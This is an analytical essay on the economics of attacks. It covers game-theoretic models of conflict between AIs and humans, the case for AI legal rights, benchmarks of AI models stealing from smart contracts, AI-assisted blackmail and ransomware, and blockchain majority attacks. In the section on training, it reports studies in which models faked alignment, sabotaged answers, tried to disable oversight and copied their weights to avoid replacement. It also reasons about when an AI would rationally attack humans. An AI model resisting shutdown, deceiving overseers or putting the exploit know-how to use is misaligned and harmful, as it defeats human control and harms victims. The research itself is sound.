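A larger penalty deters the AI only if q is greater than s, that is, if attacking makes the AI more likely to be shut down. The table shows how much better or worse off an AI would be if it attacked, assuming a gain of 10, a cost of 5 and a 90% chance of detection. The units are arbitrary.

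| Chance of shutdown despite good behaviour | F = 100 | F = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −94 | −904 |
| 50% | −44 | −404 |
| 100% | +6 | +96 |

Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 strengthens the deterrent in the first two rows but makes an attack sixteen times as attractive in the last row. Developers can therefore improve deterrence by making shutdown less likely for AIs that behave, as well as by detecting more attacks.

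All of this assumes that the AI cares about being shut down. Many goals would give it a reason to care, because an AI that no longer runs can't pursue them. If it doesn't care, F is zero and the threat of shutdown neither deters nor provokes it.

### The case for giving AIs legal rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law puts AIs with unwanted goals in the table's last row. An AI is its developer's property, and companies routinely replace software with versions that suit them better. A model whose goals overlap 40% with its owner's is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap 80%. If the AI expects its owner to replace it anyway, the threat of punishment adds no deterrent.

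They model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely, and the AI attacks by permanently taking away humans' power to interfere.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
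| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000. The numbers are invented, but only their order matters for this result. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could fit the situation, including some in which peace is easier to reach.

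The simplest remedy would be a legal right not to be shut down, which would lower s. Humans could still make the AI work for them, but the AI would be better off than if they destroyed it. In one version of the model, an AI that obeys gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. Attacking would bring the AI only 1,000, so it obeys.

This peace is fragile. If the payoff from attacking a passive opponent were 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have only 3,999 to split with an obedient AI. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer this to leaving the AI alone, so no split would satisfy both. Humans might also withdraw the right later, especially if they expected the AI to grow stronger, and an AI that foresaw this would have a reason to attack first.

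Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. For example, an AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. If either side broke the agreement, a court could award compensation. Each trade leaves both sides better off, so humans would have a reason to keep respecting the AI's rights.

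In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it would get from a successful surprise attack. In terms of the earlier inequality, trade lowers the chance of shutdown and adds the value of future trade to what an attacker gives up.

Property would also make ordinary penalties possible. A court could fine an AI according to how serious its offence was, or ban it from certain kinds of business. Salib and Goldstein suggest basing fines on how much an offence helps the AI gain power, since an AI that secretly improves its own abilities may not have harmed anyone yet.

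### Whether an AI would keep its bargains

An AI might trade honestly until it was strong enough to win, then attack. No contract could prevent this, because a successful attack could destroy the courts that would enforce it. Salib and Goldstein accept that a promise not to fight would be unenforceable. Their argument depends on future trade always being worth more than an attack.

Their model makes this easier than it might be in practice. In the model, an attack resets each player's total to the figure in the table, so an AI that had already earned 5,001 would lose by attacking for 5,000. A real attacker could probably keep much of what it had already earned, such as computers or scientific knowledge, so it would compare the attack only with the trades still to come.

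The value of those trades depends on how long the AI expects trading to last. If each trade has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the last, future trade is worth 3,000 on average, which is less than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. Trade is worth more than the attack only if that chance is below 1 in 1,667. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally mean more trades were needed, but if the chance is above this limit, no number of trades is enough. The limit comes from invented payoffs, so it is not a forecast. An AI that made thousands of trades a day might face a very small chance of each one being the last.

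A known end date causes a similar problem. In the final trade, attacking brings 5,000 and cooperating brings 3, so each side has a reason to attack then. Because each side expects this, each also has a reason to attack earlier. Salib and Goldstein agree that their result holds only if trade has no fixed end.

Rights make peace possible if trade is worth enough, but each side still does better by attacking if it expects the other to attack, so both must also trust each other to choose peace. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights early, while AIs are still too weak to pose a threat, to show that humans intend to cooperate.

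Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But people can't copy themselves or rapidly multiply their own abilities. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the rights to reproduce, to improve themselves and to keep their activities private, because each could upset the balance of power.

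### The price of power

Price still matters to an AI that seeks power, because humans own the computers it needs and it might also have to buy weapons or political influence. These purchases raise c, and large ones may attract attention, which raises q. Cheap AI labour reduces the cost of planning, but an AI without money still can't make these purchases.

A lack of money can therefore stop an AI that penalties don't deter, just as it stopped the protest movement that couldn't afford Ethereum's stake. This protection is weaker if the AI can steal computing power or persuade people to give it money. It also conflicts with the proposal to let AIs own property, since wealth that a court could confiscate could also pay for an attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and would bar AIs from buying weapons or political influence, or improving themselves without human supervision.

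Humans can also make victory less valuable to an AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which could harm an AI much more than it harmed humans. An off switch that worked only some of the time would also help, because the AI would have to allow for the chance of losing.

They illustrate the losses from fighting with a war that destroys 20% of all resources and gives each side an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would get 40% on average, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40%. If an AI had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2%, it would expect about 93% and might refuse to settle for less.

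Salib and Goldstein conclude that rights would make the most difference for AIs of moderate power. Humans can reliably control weaker AIs without giving them rights. An AI that could defeat humans while losing almost nothing, and had nothing to gain from trade, would have no reason to keep the peace.

### Training away the motive

A penalty during training can change a model's goal, whereas a fine only makes acting on that goal more expensive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards the answers those people prefer. This can work even if the model owns nothing and fears no loss. If training removes the desire for power, g falls, and the developer no longer has to keep F high enough to deter an attack.

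But training can also produce the wrong goal. Salib and Goldstein describe an AI trained to race a boat in a video game. Its developers rewarded it for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. In another experiment, an AI learned to collect apples and shields in a world full of monsters. When researchers moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed.

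Testing may not reveal an AI's unwanted goal, because an AI that understands its situation can hide the goal. In a January 2024 study that Salib and Goldstein cite, researchers trained a version of the AI model Claude to have a hidden goal. In the test environment, the model decided to pretend that it shared its developers' goals until it had passed every evaluation.

Other tests suggest models may resist losing their goals. Salib and Goldstein cite two studies from December 2024 in which versions of Claude and GPT-4 learned that their developers planned to replace them with systems that had different goals. Some introduced subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable oversight, or tried to copy to another server what they believed were their own weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned).

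These results are weaker evidence that models seek power of their own accord. In one of the December studies, the models were pursuing objectives from the testers' instructions, and in the January study, the researchers had created the hidden goal. The tests also used models that are now about two years old, and current models are much more capable.

Still, they suggest that a model may treat retraining as a loss to avoid. Retraining then becomes part of F, and s is high because developers routinely retrain and replace models. A model that acts to preserve its current goals has a reason to behave well whenever it thinks its trainers are watching. Trainers who penalise only the misconduct they notice may teach the model to hide misconduct better.

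## Experiments on the cost of attacks carried out by AI

An AI agent that steals for its owner doesn't need goals of its own. To the owner it is cheap labour, as in the invented example where AI cut the cost of forging an insurance claim from $200 to $2. Since 2025, researchers have been measuring actual costs by letting AI models attack copies of real software or search old data, then comparing the value of what the models steal or find with the bill for computing.

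### Why obscure targets were safe

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple formula for what an attack is worth to a criminal who wants money. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a flaw and building the attack

Much of the cost of an attack doesn't depend on how many people use the program, because the attacker has to study the program before finding a flaw. Suppose an attack costs $50,000 to build for a program with ten million users and $5,000 for one with ten thousand. That is half a cent per user for the popular program and 50 cents per user for the obscure one. If the attacker makes an average of 10 cents per user, attacking the popular program earns a profit of $950,000, while attacking the obscure one loses $4,000.

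If AI cut the cost of attacking the obscure program to $50, the cost per user would also be half a cent, and the attack would earn $950. This isn't much money, but the AI can go on to attack many other obscure programs.

The formula also explains why most attacks are crude. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, treats every victim the same way. Some victims would pay far more to keep a secret than to recover their files, but no criminal could afford to pay people to search a million computers for secrets. Attackers had to choose between studying a few rich victims closely and treating many alike. AI that reads and writes cheaply could let them study many victims closely, which would raise the profit per victim and lower the cost of the attack.

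An AI model's mistakes matter less to an attacker than to most other users. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value.

To test the argument, researchers had a version of Claude look for flaws in 200 browser extensions, small programs that add features to a web browser. Each had fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged 54 of them, and the researchers confirmed 19 flaws by hand, three of them serious. The computing cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw.

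Carlini and colleagues concluded that such attacks probably cost too much to be profitable in early 2025, but would be profitable if the same ability became much cheaper. Companies with millions of users paid an average reward of $501 for reports of this type of flaw. If a flaw's value rose in proportion to the number of users, one worth $501 in a program with a million users would be worth 50 cents in a program with a thousand.

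### Theft from smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out according to fixed rules. Researchers can measure the exact value of a theft from a smart contract, which is hard to do with most hacking. In November 2025, an attacker used a rounding error to take more than $120 million from Balancer, a trading service built from smart contracts.

The following month, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a test of whether AI models can carry out such thefts. They ran every attack in simulation. The work was part of a research programme supported by Anthropic, which develops Claude.

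The test uses 405 smart contracts that thieves robbed between 2020 and 2025. For each one, a model gets the contract's code, a private copy of the blockchain from around the time of the theft, and an hour. It passes if it makes a net gain of at least 0.1 of the blockchain's native coin. Ten models had eight attempts at each contract. Together they robbed 207 contracts (51%) and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

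People had written publicly about many of these thefts, so the models might have learned the answers in training. Xiao and colleagues looked separately at 34 contracts robbed after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together solved 19 of them, worth up to $4.6 million. A year earlier, models solved only 2% of such cases, worth about $5,000.

By their estimate, the money that the best models could steal doubled every 1.3 months during that year. This rate is less reliable than the number of solved cases, because two contracts account for 92% of the $4.6 million. The other 17 averaged about $22,000 each. A model's total therefore depends heavily on whether it solves one or two big cases and how thoroughly it exploits them. On one of the two largest contracts, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus also stole from other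 places with the same flaw.

### The price of a new flaw

All 405 contracts had known flaws, so the results measure the revenue from a theft but not the cost of finding a vulnerable contract. To measure that cost, Xiao and colleagues searched contracts with no known flaws. They started with 9.4 million contracts deployed on Binance Smart Chain, a blockchain similar to Ethereum, in the six months to October 2025. They kept only tokens with public code, recent trades and at least $1,000 available for trading, which left 2,849.

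Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each checked every contract once. Both found two new flaws, which together would have earned a thief $3,694. Running GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract and $1,738 per flaw. Each flaw would have brought in an average of $1,847, for an average profit of $109.

A thief breaks even when the average revenue per flaw equals the cost of checking one contract divided by the share of contracts in which the AI finds a flaw. Here that is $1.22 ÷ (2/2,849), or about $1,738. If checking became ten times cheaper and nothing else changed, each check would cost about $0.12 and the break-even revenue would be about $174 per flaw.

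| | Costs in October 2025 | Costs ten times lower |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one contract | $1.22 | $0.12 |
| Break-even revenue per flaw | $1,738 | $174 |
| Profit per flaw at $1,847 of revenue | $109 | $1,673 |
| Profit from the whole scan | $218 | $3,346 |

If the cost falls tenfold, the profit rises about fifteenfold. A thief could also use the savings to search less promising contracts. At $1.22 per check, the search pays only if at least one contract in about 1,500 has a flaw worth $1,847. At 12 cents, one in 15,000 is enough.

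The expected profit from the scan in 2025 was so small that even a weak threat of punishment could deter this thief. A 1% chance of losing $22,000 in fines or missed earnings would have cancelled it. If costs were a tenth as high, the loss would have to be about $335,000 for the same 1% chance to deter the thief.

AI may lower that chance, q, as well as c. Murphy and Stone (2025) observe in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that investigators have identified many hackers by human habits, such as reusing old code. An AI that writes each attack afresh might leave fewer of these traces.

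Costs were already falling quickly. Across four generations of Claude, the number of tokens (the short pieces of text by which AI use is billed) needed for a successful attack fell by about two-thirds in six months. At that pace, the cost of a successful attack would fall tenfold in about a year if the price per token stayed the same. But most of the $3,476 was spent checking contracts in which GPT-5 found nothing, and the cost of those checks may fall at a different rate. Thieves could also save money by choosing more carefully which contracts to check.

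The $109 profit is a rough figure because it comes from only two flaws. If GPT-5 had missed the larger one, worth about $2,500, the scan would have lost nearly $2,300. If it had found that flaw in June, when the contract's tokens were easier to sell, the scan could have made almost $17,000. The safest conclusion is that searching for new victims with AI roughly broke even in October 2025.

### Results from 2026

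*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) updated SCONE-bench in May 2026 with 12 contracts that thieves had robbed since the start of the year. In simulation, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users because of its hacking ability, robbed all 12 and took $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million.

They estimate that the money Anthropic's models take in simulation has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. As before, a few big cases affect this rate, but solving every case clearly shows that the models improved. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models this strong to become widely available between November 2026 and May 2027.

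The update covers only contracts that attackers had already robbed, so it doesn't show what finding a new flaw with Mythos Preview would cost, or how far the $1,738 figure has fallen.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent costs for building an attack. GPT-5.5 tried to rob 200 contracts from past cases, at an average cost of $2.39 each and $478 in total, and took $57.4 million in simulation. The researchers told the model which part of each contract was flawed and what kind of flaw it was. A real thief would have to spend more to find the flaws, including money spent examining contracts that turn out to be sound.

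Huang and colleagues also found signs that remembering past thefts helps models. In a separate task where models had to find the flaw themselves, they scored 12 to 16 percentage points lower on thefts from 2025 or later than on older ones. When the researchers told them where the flaw was, the gap in building attacks was only 2 to 6 points.

### Damage that earns nothing

SCONE-bench passes a model only if the attacker ends up with more money. An attack that destroyed customers' money, or permanently locked it away from everyone, would count as a failure. CyberChainBench also scores attacks by the money taken. In the formula for an attacker's expected gain, these experiments measure g and c but set v to zero.

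The scan of new contracts has the same limit. Of the 23,500 contracts that passed the other filters, 88% had less than $1,000 available for trading, so the researchers left them out. It would make sense for a thief to skip them too, but a saboteur might not, because other programs could rely on a contract with only $50 in it. Checking the 20,651 excluded contracts at $1.22 each would cost about $25,000. It is unknown how many of them have a flaw that would let someone cause damage.

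The thief's break-even figure is a rough upper limit on what a saboteur willing to disrupt any contract needs to spend, because the saboteur can use every flaw a thief can, as well as flaws that only cause damage. On the 2025 figures, a saboteur who stole nothing would still go ahead if the disruption were worth $1,738 to them. If costs were ten times lower, $174 would be enough. The protest movement that couldn't afford Ethereum's stake could easily afford this. A saboteur targeting one particular contract could have it checked for $1.22, but would probably find nothing.

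Tests on ordinary software come closer to measuring what a saboteur can do, because success means gaining control of a computer rather than money. Thieves and saboteurs both need this kind of control before they can do anything else. Cheng and colleagues report results from one such test, ExploitGym, which uses 898 flaws that developers have since fixed in widely used programs. Given two hours for each, Mythos Preview used the intended flaw to take control of the target in 157 cases. Claude Opus 4.6, a slightly older model, did so in 15. The models had a description of each flaw, and the researchers had switched off some standard defences, so real targets would be harder.

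Carlini and colleagues excluded attackers who don't want money. They reasoned that a government can already hire all the hackers it needs, so the models of early 2025 would add little. By the same reasoning, cheap AI labour makes the most difference to people with a motive but no staff, including small groups of saboteurs as well as small-time thieves.

Guarantees that ignore an attacker's motive also rest on assumptions about cost, so a designer who relies only on them still depends on such assumptions. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

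### Blackmail, extortion and phishing

The takings from other crimes are harder to estimate than those from smart contract theft, because they depend on how victims react. Researchers have mostly measured the cost of carrying out these crimes. Carlini and colleagues ran several searches that a criminal might run on stolen files, using public collections that included emails and phone calls from the energy company Enron.

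| Search | Cost of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Half a million emails, for passwords and card numbers | $60 to $100 | Over 600 passwords, about twice as many as an ordinary search tool found |
| The same emails, for secrets useful in blackmail | Several thousand dollars | One employee's affair with a colleague |
| 680 recorded phone calls | Up to $15 | Three incriminating conversations |
| One million images from the web | About $10,000 | 12 with sensitive financial information |

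The ordinary tool cost only $1.50, so paying for AI made sense if a password was worth more than about 40 cents. Blackmail needed a stronger model that could connect hints from hundreds of messages. If the affair was the only secret worth money, the blackmailer would have needed several thousand dollars from that employee to break even. Searching the images cost more than $800 per useful find.

These prices are from 2025 or earlier and were already falling. GPT-4o mini, one of the cheap models in the study, was better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4 and cost less than a hundredth as much. If prices fell tenfold, the blackmail search would cost a few hundred dollars for 150 employees, or a few dollars each.

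In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that uses AI to run an entire extortion attack once it is inside a computer. It surveys the machine, looks for valuable files, chooses what to do with them and writes a ransom note that mentions what it found. The researchers tested it in settings representing personal computers, company servers and industrial devices. Models that anyone can download for free could run the attack, although they sometimes refused a step. The experiment didn't cover breaking in or persuading the victim to pay, so it shows that AI can replace the extortionist's labour but not that the crime would be profitable.

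Raz and colleagues expect criminals to use such tools on victims who used to be worth too little to attack, and governments to use them for sabotage. The prototype can destroy files as well as lock or copy them, so it can also lower labour costs for attackers who don't intend to ask for a ransom.

Phishing uses messages that trick people into revealing passwords or installing malware. It is especially hard to test because a realistic experiment has to deceive people. Carlini and colleagues did not test their own version, partly for ethical reasons, but they cite studies suggesting that AI may already write phishing emails as well as human experts.

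AI can make phishing more profitable even if it is no more persuasive than a person. Suppose a human needs $20 worth of time to research a victim and write a convincing email, and each success brings in $1,000. To break even, the criminal needs one email in 50 to work. If AI does the same work for 10 cents, the criminal needs only one in 10,000 to work.

### Defenders with the same tools

Defenders can buy the same AI labour. Xiao and colleagues note that a model that can steal from a smart contract can also help repair it, and they published their test so that developers could check their own code. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders have little choice but to train AI to hack. Companies can train their models to refuse criminal requests, but an attacker who downloads an open model can remove that training.

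In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the companies also believed AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up for years. They may be right, but some of them sell the AI that they want defenders to use.

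Defenders have the advantage of knowing where to look. In the SCONE-bench scan, a thief had to check about 1,400 contracts to find each flaw, at a cost of $1,738, while an owner could have their one contract checked for $1.22. Each owner would have spent that $1.22 to avoid an average loss of $1.30, because the owners lose what the thief gains from the two thefts. Cheaper checks help both sides, but an owner who checks first leaves the thief nothing to find. Murphy and Stone cite Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), who reach a similar conclusion. Extra spending helps the attacker when both sides spend little, but it helps the defender when both spend a lot, because the defender can eventually find every flaw in a system that doesn't change.

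Defenders must also repair the flaws they find. In CyberChainBench, using GPT-5.5 to repair a contract cost about the same ($2.31) as using it to rob one ($2.39). Its attacks took an average of 44% of the original thief's profit, but it repaired only 23% of the contracts. These scores measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, the repair task was hard even though the model had more help with it, including a record of the original theft.

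A repair has to block theft while letting customers keep using the contract. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 99% of the thefts, but only 1% of its repairs left the contract working normally. The other 98% blocked the theft but disrupted the contract, which is what a saboteur would want. Of the 541 contracts in the collection, 388 can't be repaired at all because their developers made them impossible to change, so for most of the collection a check would have helped only before release.

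Attackers and defenders also earn different rewards. In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) built an AI system that finds and tests thefts from smart contracts, and estimated when using it would be profitable for each side. They assume that one contract in 1,000 has a suitable flaw. With the strongest model they tried, each attempt costs $3.59 and succeeds 54% of the time when there is a flaw to find. Checking 1,000 contracts therefore costs $3,590, or about $6,600 per success. Their own simulation gives a similar break-even point for attackers, about $6,000 per theft, while defenders break even only when about $60,000 is at stake.

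A thief keeps all the stolen money, while an outsider who reports a flaw receives only a reward. A reward of one-tenth of the money at risk would by itself produce a tenfold gap like this one. The gap doesn't apply to a contract's owners, who save the full amount when they find a flaw. Larger rewards would narrow it for outsiders.

Speed matters as much as price. Gervais and Zhou used past attacks to simulate a defender who has the AI system when thieves don't. If the defender spots a flaw immediately, the chance of acting before the thief does is 86% to 89%. After a week's delay, it falls to 6% to 21%. The defender would have even less time if thieves had the same system.

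Many organisations are far slower than that. Murphy and Stone cite a 2025 British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Large technology companies do much better, and Google has used AI to find a flaw in a widely used database before the flawed code was released. But many other firms run old software, have few security staff, and tend to increase their security spending only after an attack.

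Their neglect may have been reasonable. A small firm with little worth stealing could assume that no skilled hacker would spend weeks on it, which is Carlini's formula from the victim's side. The firm was relying, probably without knowing it, on a profit-based guarantee that held because human labour was expensive. Cheap AI could make defence more affordable for such a firm, but only if the firm realises before an attacker does that the guarantee no longer holds.

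AI can also add to defenders' work. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), it can write a false but plausible security report in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to review it. Developers who could fix a real flaw can also be hard to reach. When Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws in browser extensions, only one developer replied. Xiao and colleagues got no reply from the developers of the first contract in which their models found a new flaw, although a volunteer later rescued the money. They found no way to contact the developer of the second, and a real thief used that flaw to take about $1,000 four days after the AI discovered it.

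## The record of attacks on blockchains

Unlike smart contract theft, which depends on a mistake in a program, a majority attack works even when the software is sound. Attackers have carried out dozens of majority attacks on smaller currencies. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues, 2020) lists the double-spends known by February 2020.

| Currency | Date | Amount taken |
|---|---|---|
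| Bitcoin Gold | May 2018 | $17.5 million |
| Zencash | June 2018 | $600,000 |
| Vertcoin | October 2018 | $100,000 |
| Ethereum Classic | January 2019 | $1.1 million |
| Litecoin Cash | July 2019 | $50,000 |
| Expanse | July 2019 | $10 |
| Vertcoin | December 2019 | $30 |
| Bitcoin Gold | January 2020 | $70,000 |
| Bitcoin Gold | February 2020 | $120,000 |

The total is about $19.5 million, and the first Bitcoin Gold attack accounts for 90% of it. Thieves made far more in other ways, such as stealing the private keys that control people's coins. Moroz and colleagues cite an estimate that thieves stole more than $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency between 2014 and 2018.

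### Renting a majority

Attackers on small currencies don't have to buy machines, because they can rent computing power by the hour on marketplaces such as NiceHash. They also collect the new coins for the blocks they add, which pays for most of the rent. In the model that Moroz and colleagues adapt from Budish, the attacker's net cost is

(κ + Δ) · w · p_block

Here κ is the extra rent the attacker pays above the normal price of computing power, Δ is the fall in the currency's price after the attack, and w is the number of blocks the victim waits before accepting a payment. Suppose each block pays $200 and an exchange waits for 20 blocks. If the attacker pays 10% extra rent and the currency's price falls by 5%, the attack costs 15% of $4,000, or $600. If the rent is normal and the currency's price doesn't fall, the attack costs nothing, as in Budish's benchmark case.

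One of the few real attacks whose cost has been estimated was on Ethereum Classic in August 2020. The data firm Bitquery estimated that the attacker spent about $192,000 on computing power and double-spent $5.6 million, 29 times that amount.

The model predicts attacks on currencies whose computing power is easy to rent, and the record broadly fits this prediction. In February 2020, NiceHash regularly offered for rent about 70 times the computing power of the Expanse network, but only 2% of Ethereum's and 0.5% of Bitcoin's. Moroz and colleagues knew of no majority attack on Ethereum or Bitcoin since 2015.

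But some currencies escaped even though an attack would have been easy. Bitcoin Cash uses the same puzzles as Bitcoin, so one large Bitcoin mining pool could have attacked it with more than three times the computing power of the whole Bitcoin Cash network. The Reorg Tracker, a monitoring tool, found no double-spending on Bitcoin Cash in about seven months.

The $10 and $30 attacks don't fit a profit motive very well. They may have been tests or vandalism, and they suggest that attacking a very small currency cost almost nothing.

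### When victims fight back

After the 2018 attack, Bitcoin Gold's developers changed the puzzle so that attackers couldn't use the computing power they had gathered. In January 2020, somebody attacked Bitcoin Gold again, replacing about 15 blocks at a time. The exchange Binance, which had been waiting for 12 blocks before letting customers withdraw deposits, raised the wait to 20.

The following month, some victims apparently started attacking back. The Reorg Tracker recorded eight double-spends on Bitcoin Gold, which seem to form three fights. Two consisted of an attack and a counterattack, and the third went on for two more double-spends. Nobody knows who the participants were.

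Moroz and colleagues argue that the threat of a counterattack could prevent attacks altogether. Suppose someone double-spends $10,000 at an exchange. The exchange can also rent computing power, extend the original record until it is longer again, and recover the money. The attacker can then do the same.

If the currency's falling price reduces the prize by another $1,000 each round, the fight soon stops being worthwhile. An exchange that would also lose more than $1,000 worth of reputation by giving up can hold out longer than the attacker, so in the model an attacker who foresees this never starts.

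Attackers did start a fight on Bitcoin Gold, perhaps because no one had fought back before. The model also assumes that each round is less profitable than the last, but Bitcoin Gold's price rose after the January attack. A saboteur might welcome a long fight, since every round disrupts more payments.

### Qubic's campaign against Monero

Monero is a currency that hides who pays whom, and people mine it on ordinary computer processors. In 2025, Qubic, a much smaller blockchain project led by Sergey Ivancheglo, began recruiting Monero's miners. It sold the Monero they mined, used some of the proceeds to buy and destroy its own QUBIC tokens, and paid the miners a bonus.

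Qubic said in a press release on The Defiant, *Qubic Just Mined Monero and Redefined What Proof of Work Can Be*, that a processor could earn $3.13 a day with Qubic, compared with $0.64 from mining Monero directly. Between May and late July, Qubic's share of Monero's computing power grew from under 2% to over 27%, according to The Block's *Qubic's bid for 51% of Monero's hashrate sparks controversy* (2025). Monero users then organised a boycott. DL News' *Monero miners lampoon Qubic’s thwarted 51% attack as publicity stunt* put the share below 14% soon afterwards, but it later rose again.

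Ivancheglo had said that Qubic would try to take a majority of Monero's computing power in August and would stop reporting its own. On August 12, Qubic announced that it had reached 51% and replaced six blocks of Monero's record. The exchange Kraken paused Monero deposits as a precaution, DL News reported.

The evidence that Qubic held a majority of the computing power was weak. Rekt's anonymous article *Hashrate Heist or Hype?* traces the claim to a stretch of 122 blocks, of which Qubic mined 63. A miner who can choose which stretch to publicise can pick a lucky one. Deshe's *The Qubic Minority Report* analyses the normal variation in mining and finds no sign that Qubic ever held more than 35% of the computing power.

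In *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, Lee and Kim reconstructed the campaign in more detail. Monero's blocks don't reveal who mined them, so to identify Qubic's, the researchers combined patterns in the blocks with Qubic's instructions to its miners and the keys it released each week. Qubic's share approached or passed 50% in a few individual hours but never reached 51% over a whole day or week.

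### Why the strategy lost money

Qubic used selfish mining, which means keeping new blocks secret for a while. Suppose the public record ends at block 100. A selfish miner finds block 101, hides it, and then finds block 102. When someone else publishes a competing block 101, the selfish miner releases both hidden blocks. The network switches to the longer record, and the other miner's work is wasted.

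The tactic can also waste the selfish miner's own work, because the rest of the network may get ahead while the blocks are hidden. If the selfish miner has a share m of the computing power and other miners never build on its block in a tie, its long-run share of accepted blocks is

R = (4m²(1 − m)² − m³) / (1 − m − 2m² + m³)

A miner with a share m of the computing power earns a share m of the rewards by mining honestly, and selfish mining earns more only when m is above one-third. Over the whole campaign, other miners rarely built on Qubic's block in a tie, because it tended to reach them late.

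Lee and Kim identified ten periods in which Qubic seems to have mined selfishly. Its share of the computing power ranged from 23.8% to 38.3% and averaged 28.3%. At that average, the formula predicts 24.6% of accepted blocks. Qubic received 25.8%, which is more than the formula predicts but less than it would have received by mining honestly. In eight of the ten periods, its share of ties won was higher than its share of the computing power, which may help explain why it did better than predicted. In one period, it won 60% of ties with 34% of the computing power. Its share of the computing power was above a third in five periods, but it received more than an honest miner's share of blocks in only two.

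Monero's puzzles become easier when blocks arrive slowly, so Qubic recovered some of the loss between these periods. It still earned only 11,045 blocks, 4.0% fewer than the approximately 11,505 it would have earned by mining honestly. Lee and Kim found that Qubic sometimes mined two competing blocks itself, which wastes work and can't be part of a sensible plan. They suspect it had trouble coordinating its miners.

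Monero's supporters also intercepted some of Qubic's messages, rebuilt its hidden blocks and tried to publish them early. Qubic responded by encrypting the messages and leaving out information needed to rebuild the blocks. Lee and Kim couldn't tell whether the interference reduced Qubic's earnings.

In the worst disruption, on September 14, the Monero network replaced 18 blocks and cancelled 118 payments, ForkLog reported. Users normally wait for 10 blocks before treating a payment as final, so this could have reversed payments they had already accepted. Many blamed Qubic, but bitbank, a Japanese exchange, reported that the cause was unconfirmed and that Ivancheglo denied involvement.

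### How publicity could have paid

The 4% shortfall was small in dollars. An analyst's estimate in The Block put Monero's payments to miners at about $130,000 a day in July. Monero adds a block about every two minutes, so 460 blocks were worth roughly $83,000.

Qubic's tokens were worth about $300 million in total, according to another Qubic press release, *Qubic Overtakes Monero’s Hash Rate in Live “51% Takeover Demo”*, published in The Defiant. If the campaign's backers owned a tenth of the tokens and could sell them at the higher price, a rise of less than 0.3% would have covered the lost mining income. The token rose by more than 70% in two weeks that summer, while Monero fell by 5%, according to DL News.

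A higher token price would also have helped Qubic recruit, because it paid miners and validators in its own token, QUBIC. In the round that included the claimed takeover, it paid them about $200,000 worth, according to ChainCatcher's *Qubic Releases Monero 51% Attack Experiment Report*. In the same round it destroyed only about $55,000 worth of tokens, too little to have much effect on the price of a $300 million currency, so publicity probably affected the price more than the buying did.

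Qubic publicised the campaign, sold the Monero it mined and bought its own tokens. The rest of this account is inference. QUBIC's price might have risen for other reasons, and there is no public evidence that anyone behind the campaign sold tokens at a profit. Anyone who held QUBIC from August 1 to October 17 lost 43.2%.

Qubic may not have wanted to hurt Monero. Ivancheglo called the campaign an "economic demo" and said he wanted to warn people about attackers with worse intentions. A wallet company executive who dismissed the campaign as a stunt told DL News that Qubic's income depended on selling Monero at a good price. Lee and Kim say only that Qubic's promotion and its payments to miners suggest incentives beyond mining rewards.

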